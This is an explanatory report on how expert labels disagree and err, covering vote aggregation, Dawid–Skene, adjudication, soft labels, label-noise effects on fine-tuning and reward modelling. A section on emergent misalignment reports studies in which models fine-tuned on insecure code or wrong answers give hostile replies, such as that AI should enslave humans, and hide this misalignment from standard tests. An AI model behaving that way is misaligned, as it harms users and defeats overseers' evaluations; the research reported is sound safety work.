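The way severity ratings were converted to outcomes may also explain much of the difference between the two consensus models. The consultants were never asked to predict discharge or death, and a doctor could reasonably rate a dying patient D rather than E. In a second test, Sylolypavan and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over a patient's last five hours, with A as 1 and E as 5. The selective vote again did much better than the full one when only an average of exactly 1 counted as discharge and only an average above 4 counted as death. When averages up to 3 counted as discharge and averages of 4 or more counted as death, all the consultants' models improved and the selective vote was only slightly ahead.

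Learnable labels aren't necessarily correct. If a consultant rated every patient B, a model could learn those labels perfectly, even if many of them were wrong. Consultants 2 and 8 both gave labels that were among the most learnable, but one gave a C to 3.3% of patients and the other to 36.7%. Sylolypavan and colleagues point out that such differences may be clinically useful, and that even their selective vote can erase these differences.

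They also conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should settle disagreements. They couldn't test this directly because the anonymous data didn't show which consultants were more senior. Instead, they checked whether the most learnable labels also produced the best models on the Bern data. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the existence of a super expert. But with 11 consultants, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.85, so the relationship could be strong or absent. An outstanding doctor might also use subtle rules that no classifier could learn from 60 examples, so the study could easily have missed a super expert.

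### Estimating each annotator's errors

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error pattern together, without an answer key. An error pattern records how often an annotator gives each answer when each label is true. The method works as follows:

1. Guess the probability of each true label in each case, for example from the share of votes.
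2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how common each label is and what each annotator's error pattern is.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate the probability of each true label in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. In slightly different notation, it is

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ₁(z₁ | k) × θ₂(z₂ | k) × …

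Here π_k is how common label k is, and θ₁(z₁ | k) is the probability that the first annotator gives their answer, z₁, when k is the true label. The results are then scaled to add up to one.

Suppose 20% of drone situations call for slowing down. Controllers A and B each notice half of these, and wrongly say "decelerate" in 10% of the other situations. Controller C notices 90% of them, and wrongly says "decelerate" in 2% of the others. In one situation, A and B say "hold" and C says "decelerate". The formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 for "decelerate" and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.013 for "hold". After scaling, "decelerate" has a probability of 78%, even though two of the three controllers said "hold". When the method next updates the error patterns, this situation counts as 0.78 of a missed "decelerate" for each of A and B.

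The Dawid–Skene model can improve on majority vote. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotators were adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as tends to happen with subtle signs of disease. However, the simulated annotators voted independently, as the model assumes.

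When experts share errors, the model can overrate the experts who make them. Suppose four controllers follow the same bad rule in a tenth of all situations, and a fifth controller is always right. The four agree every time, so the model estimates that they are never wrong and that the fifth controller is wrong a tenth of the time. Collecting more cases reduces the statistical uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts wherever their decisions are consistent, but warns that this consistency may come from a shared false belief or bias.

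The Dawid–Skene model also treats differences in experts' values as errors. If one clinician sends patients to the emergency department at a 9% risk and the others do so only at 33%, the model will probably record the first clinician's extra referrals as false alarms and correct for them.

It also assumes that all cases with the same true label are equally hard. An extension called GLAD gives each annotator an ability α and each case an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to 1 / (1 + e^−αβ). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only half the time when β is 0. GLAD can handle cases that leave everyone guessing, but not cases that mislead everyone, because the votes look the same as those on an easy case with the opposite answer.

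Triage raises another difficulty because urgency is a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining ratings from AI judges, shows that the Dawid–Skene model is wrong when the underlying quantity is continuous, and that in some settings it never reliably beats a plain average, however many items are rated.

The model also needs a lot of labels. For the five-point intensive care scale, it would have to estimate 20 separate error rates for each consultant from 60 labels. The method that Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues propose in *When Annotators Disagree* needs far less data because it assumes that all annotators have the same error pattern and make independent mistakes. It can then estimate the error rates from how often annotators agree. But it also assumes that the pattern is symmetric, meaning that annotators mistake an emergency for a minor problem exactly as often as the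 reverse. This is unlikely in triage, where a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm.

### Discussion until agreement

Experts can also discuss their disagreements, a process researchers call adjudication. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested this on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they all agreed.

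According to the final grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of them, and their majority vote found 88.1%. The specialists recognised the other 25 cases only after discussion, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no retinopathy. The vote had also wrongly flagged ten healthier eyes, so most of its serious mistakes were missed cases, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

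If the specialists' misses had been independent, their majority would have found about 87% of the cases, so voting helped about as much as independence would predict. This is weak evidence that the misses were independent, because the specialists discussed only images on which they disagreed. If all three missed the disease, the image stayed in the data as healthy.

A retina specialist looked at why the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists differed from the final grades on 193 images. The most common reason (36%) was that they had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved marks that weren't part of the eye, such as dust on the camera lens. The same dust can appear in many photographs and cause the same mistake repeatedly.

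Other disagreements were about definitions. When judging swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters away (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), while others counted them only up to one. They settled on one disc diameter for these images, although the project had used two for an earlier set. Agreeing on a definition makes labels consistent, but it doesn't show which definition is better for patients.

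Discussion takes a lot of experts' time, and Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 images, 0.22% of those with which they developed their model. They trained the model on existing grades and used the adjudicated images to choose settings such as image resolution. Their final model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthier one. The new model also had more training data and a newer design, so the improvement can't all be attributed to adjudication.

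The evidence is stronger that adjudicated labels help developers recognise an improvement. When Krause and colleagues raised the image resolution, their model's AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades but barely changed against the specialists' majority vote. A microaneurysm may fill less than one pixel of a low-resolution image. If a sharper image helps the model find one that the majority missed, scoring against the majority vote counts the correct finding as a mistake.

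*Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* later found a similar pattern. Five specialists grading alone missed 45 of 225 positives for diabetic retinopathy but raised only six false alarms in 1,275 negatives. For nerve damage from glaucoma, they missed only 14 of 230 positives but raised 94 false alarms in 1,270 negatives. So even the direction of experts' errors can differ from one disease to another.

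Some researchers save money by adjudicating fewer cases. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, when the algorithm and a regional grader agreed on an image that had not gone to the specialists, their shared grade became the correct answer. If both made the same mistake, the algorithm's wrong grade would be scored as correct.

Discussion among experts can bring out facts that only one of them noticed, which no voting formula can do. But the most senior or most stubborn person may win the argument. If the experts differ over how much risk to accept, their consensus is a compromise, and the final label doesn't show that they disagreed.

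### Soft labels and the case for keeping disagreement

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If 18 physicians choose one option and seven choose another, the target is 72% and 28%. Training minimises −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k is the share of annotators who chose answer k and p_k is the model's probability for it. For a single case, this loss is lowest when p_k equals q_k for every answer, so the model learns to predict how experts would split.

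A single label can hide disagreement about whether a chatbot conversation is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They later removed 19 raters for poor work. In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A developer who used the expert label instead of the majority vote would therefore change about a third of the training targets, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe".

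It is not obvious whether to train on the experts' labels or the crowd's. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they know the company's policy better, but the crowd may know more about what users find harmful. Keeping both sets of labels lets developers decide later and change the decision if necessary.

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. With three annotators, that share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is a very rough estimate of how a profession would divide. The share also depends on who is on the panel, and it doesn't distinguish a careless minority from a principled one. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that it is hard to separate sincere disagreement from error.

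Separate soft labels for each demographic group would solve only part of this problem. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared the DICES raters with GPT-4. Raters of the same race and gender often varied as much in how closely they agreed with GPT-4 as the full set of raters did. A group average can therefore hide much of the disagreement that developers want to keep.

Chew and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a single target makes sense. In their basic model, the chance that annotator i labels case j correctly on occasion t depends on the sum

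μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ stands for the true label, βⱼ for the difficulty of the case, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable tendencies and σᵢⱼₜ for temporary influences such as tiredness. A second version replaces μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the difference between the annotator's own considered reading of the case and the shared one. If these differences are small, it makes sense to combine the labels. If they are large, combining them erases real differences of opinion.

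Chew and colleagues tested whether disagreement in their sentence-pair data came from difficult cases that each had one correct answer. They used the second round, in which the four annotators judged each other's labels and reasons. If that explanation were right, acceptance should have depended mainly on the case, but it depended at least as much on who was judging. On the model's log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges and 0.97 between cases. Particular pairs of annotators also tended to accept or reject each other's answers, with a standard deviation of 0.48.

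On ambiguous items, the odds that annotators departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that they later rejected their own label were about a third lower. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from careful but different interpretations. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people differ. Chew and colleagues note that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

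### Advice fitted to one controller or to many

Another way to keep disagreement is to train a separate model for each expert. The MAHALO project tested whether air traffic controllers would prefer advice from a model of their own choices. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports results for 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each first resolved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, repeated six times). Four to six weeks later, they received advice on two of the same conflicts. The advice followed their own earlier choices, the group's choices or an algorithm that ignored their preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours.

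The controllers rated how much they agreed with each piece of advice:

| Experiment | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised advice above personal and group advice |
| Italy, conflict B | No consistent difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised advice above group advice |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group advice above optimised advice |

Personal advice did better than group advice in only one of the four comparisons. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, at least when the display gave no explanation.

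One reason may be that the personal models were weak. The researchers didn't have enough data to train a network for each controller, so they built each model from patterns in that controller's six solutions to a conflict. A few controllers were very consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the two. The optimised advice also differed between countries, aiming for a separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when the target was close to the separation they preferred.

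*Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the project's guidelines, concludes that fitting advice to a group brings no added benefit in acceptance or agreement. This seems too strong, because group advice beat optimised advice in the second Swedish conflict. The recommendation not to make imitation the main goal is easier to defend. The guidelines suggest looking for the best solution and adjusting it to the controller's preferences where appropriate. Preferred separation distance is a good candidate for adjustment, because controllers could set it without the system having to copy everything else they do.

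### The controller must still give one instruction

One objection to keeping disagreement is that a controller must eventually give the pilot a single instruction, even if experts split 60/40 between turning left and turning right. The MAHALO guidelines note that under time pressure, controllers generally want any workable solution, and a list of how their colleagues would have voted would probably slow them down.

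This is a good reason to show the controller one instruction, but not to throw away the other labels before training. Suppose that 30% of experts would slow a drone down and 70% would hold its speed. A majority label records only "hold". If a model is trained on the percentages instead, a cautious operator can set it to recommend slowing down whenever it predicts that at least 10% of experts would do so. The operator can also change this threshold later without collecting new labels.

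A threshold like this needs testing against what happens in flight, because the share of votes isn't the probability of a collision. The system also has to choose one complete plan for all the drones in a conflict and check that the plan keeps them apart.

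## What training does with wrong and inconsistent labels

A fine-tuned model learns how often each label occurs in each kind of situation, including the wrong labels. Suppose 100 training examples describe almost the same situation, with 70 labelled "hold" and 30 labelled "decelerate". The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives "hold" a probability of 70%, just as it would be if every example had a soft label of 70% "hold" and 30% "decelerate". If the model then always picks its most probable action, it picks the majority label, "hold", every time.

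This applies to a model with plenty of data. With less data, a large model can memorise individual labels and repeat the mistakes in them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites research which found that neural networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise the odd labels later. Stopping training early therefore helps, as does training only a small set of added parameters, which Sharifi and colleagues did with their drone model.

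### Random errors mainly cost data

Suppose annotators choose between two actions and independently pick the wrong one with probability r. Among n labels for the same kind of situation, the right action leads by (1 − 2r)n on average, while chance variation in that lead grows only with √n. The ratio of the lead to the variation is therefore proportional to (1 − 2r)√n. To keep that ratio constant as r rises, developers need about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information, so collecting more doesn't help.

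A proof in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) makes this a guarantee. If every situation in a group calls for the same action and r is 10%, 15 labels are enough for the majority to be right with at least 99% probability. When r is 40%, the guarantee requires 231 labels.

The same factor applies to choosing between whole models. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that a model that is wrong on a share R of cases disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

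r + (1 − 2r)R

When r is 40%, a model that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 41% of the labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 42%. The better model's lead has shrunk from five percentage points to one, so detecting it takes many more examples. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that with enough examples, picking the model that disagrees least with the labels still works. *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017) proves that the factor of 1/(1 − 2r)² is unavoidable for one simple family of models, even if the learner can choose which cases people label.

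### Errors that more data can't reveal

Suppose every controller says "hold" at a certain kind of crossing. Holding may be safe there, or the drones should slow down and the controllers may all have learned the same bad habit. The labels are identical in both cases, so any given training method produces the same model in both, and the data can't show whether that model is safe.

Diochnos presents a result by Kearns and Li in which an adversary can replace some of the training examples. If the adversary controls one example in 11, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 10%, because the adversary can make two different labelling rules produce the same data. A misconception that experts share can hide the correct rule in the same way, even though experts aren't adversaries.

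Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why comparing several experts' numerical labels doesn't reveal the true value. If the true value were higher by some amount and every expert's error were lower by the same amount, their answers would stay the same.

A good fit to the labels can be misleading when annotators share an error. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the best possible model still disagrees with about 10% of the labels however much data it has, and developers can use this disagreement to estimate the error rate. Shared errors usually follow a pattern, such as a bad rule for one kind of crossing. A flexible model can learn the pattern and match every label, so developers would estimate an error rate of zero.

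Most real mistakes probably fall somewhere in between, because some situations are harder to judge than others. The standard theoretical version is Massart noise, in which each situation has its own error rate, always below one half. The right label is therefore still the majority label in every situation, and a flexible model with unlimited data would learn it.

But hard cases carry less weight in training. When a model gets a case wrong, its expected disagreement with the label rises by 1 − 2r, where r is the rate at which experts mislabel that case. The increase is 1 if experts always label the case correctly, but only 0.2 if they get it wrong 40% of the time. Suppose training must choose between two imperfect models. Model A is wrong on 4% of cases, all of which experts always label correctly, and model B is wrong on 10%, all of which experts mislabel 40% of the time. In every hundred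 cases, A disagrees with four more labels than a perfect model would, and B with two more. Training would favour B, although it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. This is worrying in safety-critical work, where the hard cases are often the dangerous ones.

If experts are wrong more than half the time in some situation, the majority label is wrong, and more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong action.

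### When the important action is rare

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 drone situations call for deceleration, and 2% of all labels are random flips between "decelerate" and "other". On average, the labels look like this:

| Right action | Labelled "decelerate" | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Decelerate | 98 | 2 |
| Other | 198 | 9,702 |

The dataset is 98% correct, but 198 of its 296 "decelerate" labels are wrong, or about two thirds.

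This looks disastrous, yet the model's top choice can survive it. The 198 wrong labels are spread over 9,900 ordinary situations. If the model can recognise the situations that call for slowing down, it learns that 98% of examples like them say "decelerate", compared with 2% of examples like the ordinary ones. In general, if p is the true probability that a situation calls for deceleration, the model learns

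q = 0.02 + 0.96p

and q is above 50% exactly when p is.

The top choice is less safe when the model memorises its training labels. An ordinary situation that resembles nothing else in the data has a 2% chance of being labelled wrongly, and a model that has memorised the wrong label will slow a drone down for no reason.

It also fails when the errors aren't random. Suppose controllers label 60 of the 100 situations that call for slowing down as "other" because the signs are subtle, and all the remaining labels are correct. If the model can't tell those 60 from the other 40, it learns that "other" is the more likely answer for all 100, and it never slows down. The dataset would contain only 60 wrong labels, compared with 200 in the random case, and would be 99.4% correct.

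Random flips distort the probabilities enough to cause trouble before they change the top choice. An operator who thinks a missed deceleration is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one should slow down whenever p is above 1%. But random flips give every situation a q of at least 2%, so a system that applied this threshold to q would always slow down. If a missed deceleration is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9.1%, and the system would slow down whenever p is above 7.4%, which is only slightly too cautious. But if 10% of the labels were flipped, q would be at least 10% in every situation, and the system would always slow down at this threshold too.

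Developers can reverse the formula to recover p if they know the error rate quite precisely. If they assume a rate of 1% when it is 2%, the corrected probability for a completely ordinary situation is 1.02%, still just above the cautious operator's threshold.

Giving rare labels more weight is a common remedy for their scarcity, but it can make labelling errors more harmful. Suppose a developer counts each "decelerate" example 99 times because ordinary situations are 99 times as common. If two out of 100 ordinary situations are wrongly labelled "decelerate", they now count as 198 examples of slowing down, against 98 of carrying on, and the model's top choice becomes "decelerate" everywhere.

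### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Researchers can test these predictions by corrupting correct labels and fine-tuning a model on the result. The error rates they use are plausible, since Bucarelli and colleagues cite a survey that puts the share of wrong labels in some real datasets between 8.0% and 38.5%.

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, researchers flipped labels that said whether a review was positive or negative. The table shows the accuracy of three fine-tuned models, in per cent:

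| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

All three models did much worse at 40% than at 20%, as the theory predicts for a fixed amount of data. Spelling mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point, so errors in the labels are much more harmful than errors in the text.

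The finer differences are unreliable. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. On a question-answering task, its F1 score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 when 30% of the answers were wrong, but only to 73.9 when 40% were. The models are also small and old, and a current one might be less affected by wrong labels.

Choosing from a fixed list of options is closer to choosing a tactical action. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a 395-million-parameter model, on 2,818 examples of such choices, for instance which department should handle a support ticket. They corrupted some of the training labels and tested the model on 1,065 new items whose labels they left unchanged.

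| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10% random errors | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20% confusable errors | 79.4% | 72.2% |

For the confusable errors, Khan and Misri replaced the right option with the wrong one that a model trained on clean labels was most likely to confuse it with. For example, they labelled questions about logging in as questions about passwords. This lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as the same number of random errors did. The right label still had a clear majority for every option, so a large enough dataset should have overcome the errors, but 2,818 examples were too few.

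Confidence fell much faster than accuracy. With 40% random errors, the model was right 78% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of 54%. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a model that learns the frequencies in the data shouldn't give any answer a probability above 60%. Khan and Misri also calibrated the model's probabilities on corrupted labels, which may explain part of the drop.

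They estimate that the full dataset with 20% random errors was worth about as much as a clean dataset 39% of its size. For half the dataset, the figure was 34%. The formula for two options gives 36%, but the close match is probably partly luck, because most of the questions had more than two options and each figure comes from a single run. With confusable errors, the dataset was worth only as much as a clean one 16% of its size.

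Experts' mistakes are more likely to resemble the confusable errors. A controller who misjudges a closing speed may well choose "hold" instead of "decelerate", but is unlikely to choose "accelerate". So a measured error rate of 20% in expert labels could do more damage than the simple formula predicts.

Khan and Misri say that their results aren't evidence about human labels, because a language model produced all the labels they used. Human errors may be worse, since earlier studies cited in both papers found that realistic annotation errors degraded models' performance more than artificial ones did.

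### When the model outdoes its teacher

A model can become better than the expert it learned from if training averages out some of the expert's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this in 2023 by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from the labels of one at the level of GPT-2 and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 90% after training on correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap.

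Burns and colleagues studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their result depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes, so it may not be good news for everyone who trains on imperfect expert labels.

Li and Cai work this out for students that find the best fit within a fixed set of features, judged by squared error. The student inherits any part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It also adds an error of its own, A, for any part of the truth that it can't represent. So

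student's error = inherited part of the teacher's error + A

and the student beats its teacher when the part it filters out is larger than A. Li and Cai give two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. In one the student's error is 3, and in the other it is 6, which is worse than the teachers'.

This is close to the difference between random and shared error. If a tired controller sometimes presses the wrong key, nothing in the prompt predicts the mistake, so the model can't learn to repeat it. But if a controller always underestimates the speed of the faster drones, the model can easily learn that error from the speeds in the prompt.

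In a bound discussed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), the student's gain depends on its misfit, meaning how far its answers depart from the teacher's labels:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

A student that matches every label has no misfit and so can't improve on its teacher. But a large misfit doesn't prove that the student has improved, because ε can be large too.

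Other theoretical work shows how much the gain can vary. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions there is no gain. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when data is plentiful, a student can correct its teacher's labels early in training and then get worse if training goes on too long.

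Developers can't tell from the experts' labels alone which case they are in. In another example from Li and Cai, training on a particular teacher either raises the squared error by 1 or lowers it by 3, depending on which of two possible truths holds. Both fit everything the developer can observe without correct labels. With a small number of trustworthy labels, developers can tell which case applies. The number needed to weight the teachers depends on how many teachers there are and doesn't grow with the size of the student.

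These results apply to fairly simple models, and a language model that chooses flight actions may behave differently. Burns and colleagues' student had also probably learned a lot about its test tasks before it was trained on any weak labels. A general language model has probably learned much more about grammar or common sense than about keeping drones apart, so its prior knowledge would help less when an expert is wrong. The researchers also had correct answers to show that the student had improved, and many expert decisions have no such answers.

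### When wrong answers change behaviour elsewhere

In some experiments, training on wrong labels has also changed how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and none mentioned it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave hostile or harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

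When users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, Betley and colleagues saw no similar effect. They suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. This is mildly reassuring about expert labels, because an honest mistake doesn't usually look like sabotage. But other kinds of wrong answers also have this effect.

Every answer in Betley and colleagues' main dataset was bad, while most expert labels are presumably right. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI varied the share of bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers in a health advice dataset were subtly wrong, and when 75% of those in a code dataset were bad. When 5% of answers were bad, the model still passed the researchers' tests, but an internal signal they associate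 with a "toxic persona" had already risen.

The usual tests can miss misalignment caused by bad training data, so an expert dataset with 5% or 10% errors may be less safe than it seems. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the models were asked to put their answers in a template that looked like code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

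Later fine-tuning on good data can also leave some misalignment in place. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment on their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code, and the models still misbehaved when prompts resembled the insecure-code training data.

A small number of bad examples can misalign a model if the dataset contains nothing else. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Training on only 5% of the set, about 295 examples, gave roughly the same rate. Some examples had much more influence than others. Removing a random fifth barely changed the result, but removing the least influential fifth raised the rate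 to almost 55%.

Harmless wrong answers can also have this effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school maths problems. When trained on the mildest mistakes, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with more than 60% when trained on the most absurd. The researchers found a similar pattern for trivia, cooking and sport, and the effect was larger the more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers. They didn't vary the share of wrong answers, so their results can't show what a small share would do.

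Their results also don't quite match those of Wang and colleagues, who found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. One possible reason is that models trained on obviously wrong advice often gave absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates depend heavily on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a loss of general ability can look like misalignment. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

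If disbelief is what matters, the expert labels to worry about are those that contradict strong evidence in the model's earlier training data. These would include random slips, but slips are a small minority of the labels in most datasets. A shared error could be more of a problem. For example, a hospital's triage labels might follow an outdated rule that contradicts most of the medical literature the model was trained on. The model would then be trained on many confident answers that it disbelieves, all wrong in the same way. None of these studies tested this.

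There are reasons to expect weaker effects from real expert labels. Language models wrote most of the bad answers in these experiments, usually because they were told to. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Experts also make most of their mistakes on difficult cases. In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread less from tasks the model had learned less well.

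Label format probably matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when researchers rewrote bad advice as code, or the reverse, without changing the content. A one-word action such as "hold" has a very different format from an answer to a personal question, so a model trained on bad action labels may behave normally in conversation. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, developers should also ask such a model unrelated questions in the format of its training prompts.

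## Labels that compare two answers

A worried patient's question has many good answers, so a single labelled answer makes a poor target for a chatbot. Developers often show raters two answers to the same question instead and ask which is better. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a formula for one. Raters also don't need to share a scale, because two nurses who would give the same answer 6 and 8 out of 10 may still agree that it is better than another.

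Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It differs from the drone model's GRPO training, where a formula compared each response with a program's label. The same paper cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed.

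### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log P for the answers that raters chose.

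The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. This means comparisons can't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both answers tell someone with a heart attack to rest at home, one is still labelled as better.

The formula also has only one way to explain a split vote. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Two very different situations can produce this number:

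- Both answers send the patient to the emergency department, and A is slightly clearer. All raters value A 0.41 points above B, and their choices vary because the two are so close.
- A sends the patient to the emergency department and B recommends seeing a doctor tomorrow. Six in ten raters value A five points above B, and the other four value B five points above A.

In the second case, each group chooses its favourite answer 99.3% of the time, so A gets 59.9% of the votes. The reward model therefore learns almost the same lead for A in both cases. A chatbot that always gives answer A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it overrides 40% of raters on something they care about a lot. Collecting more votes would measure the 0.41 lead more precisely but would not show which case produced it.

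Replacing the vote split with a majority label makes this worse, because the loss then keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that reward models trained on soft labels produce smaller score gaps than those trained on majority labels.

### How much of the data is wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of noisy labels in five public datasets:

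| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that a model's predictions suggest are wrong. The usual method trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with different parts until every example has a prediction. It then calculates the model's typical confidence in each label. The program flags an example if the model's confidence in a label other than the recorded one is above the typical level for that label.

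A flagged label can be an honest opinion. Suppose raters split 60–40 on every pair in a dataset, nobody makes a mistake, and the model predicts these percentages exactly. The model's average confidence in the recorded label is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Every minority vote goes against a prediction of 60%, which is above that average, so the program flags all of them. The estimated noise is then 40%, very close to the figure for HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic.

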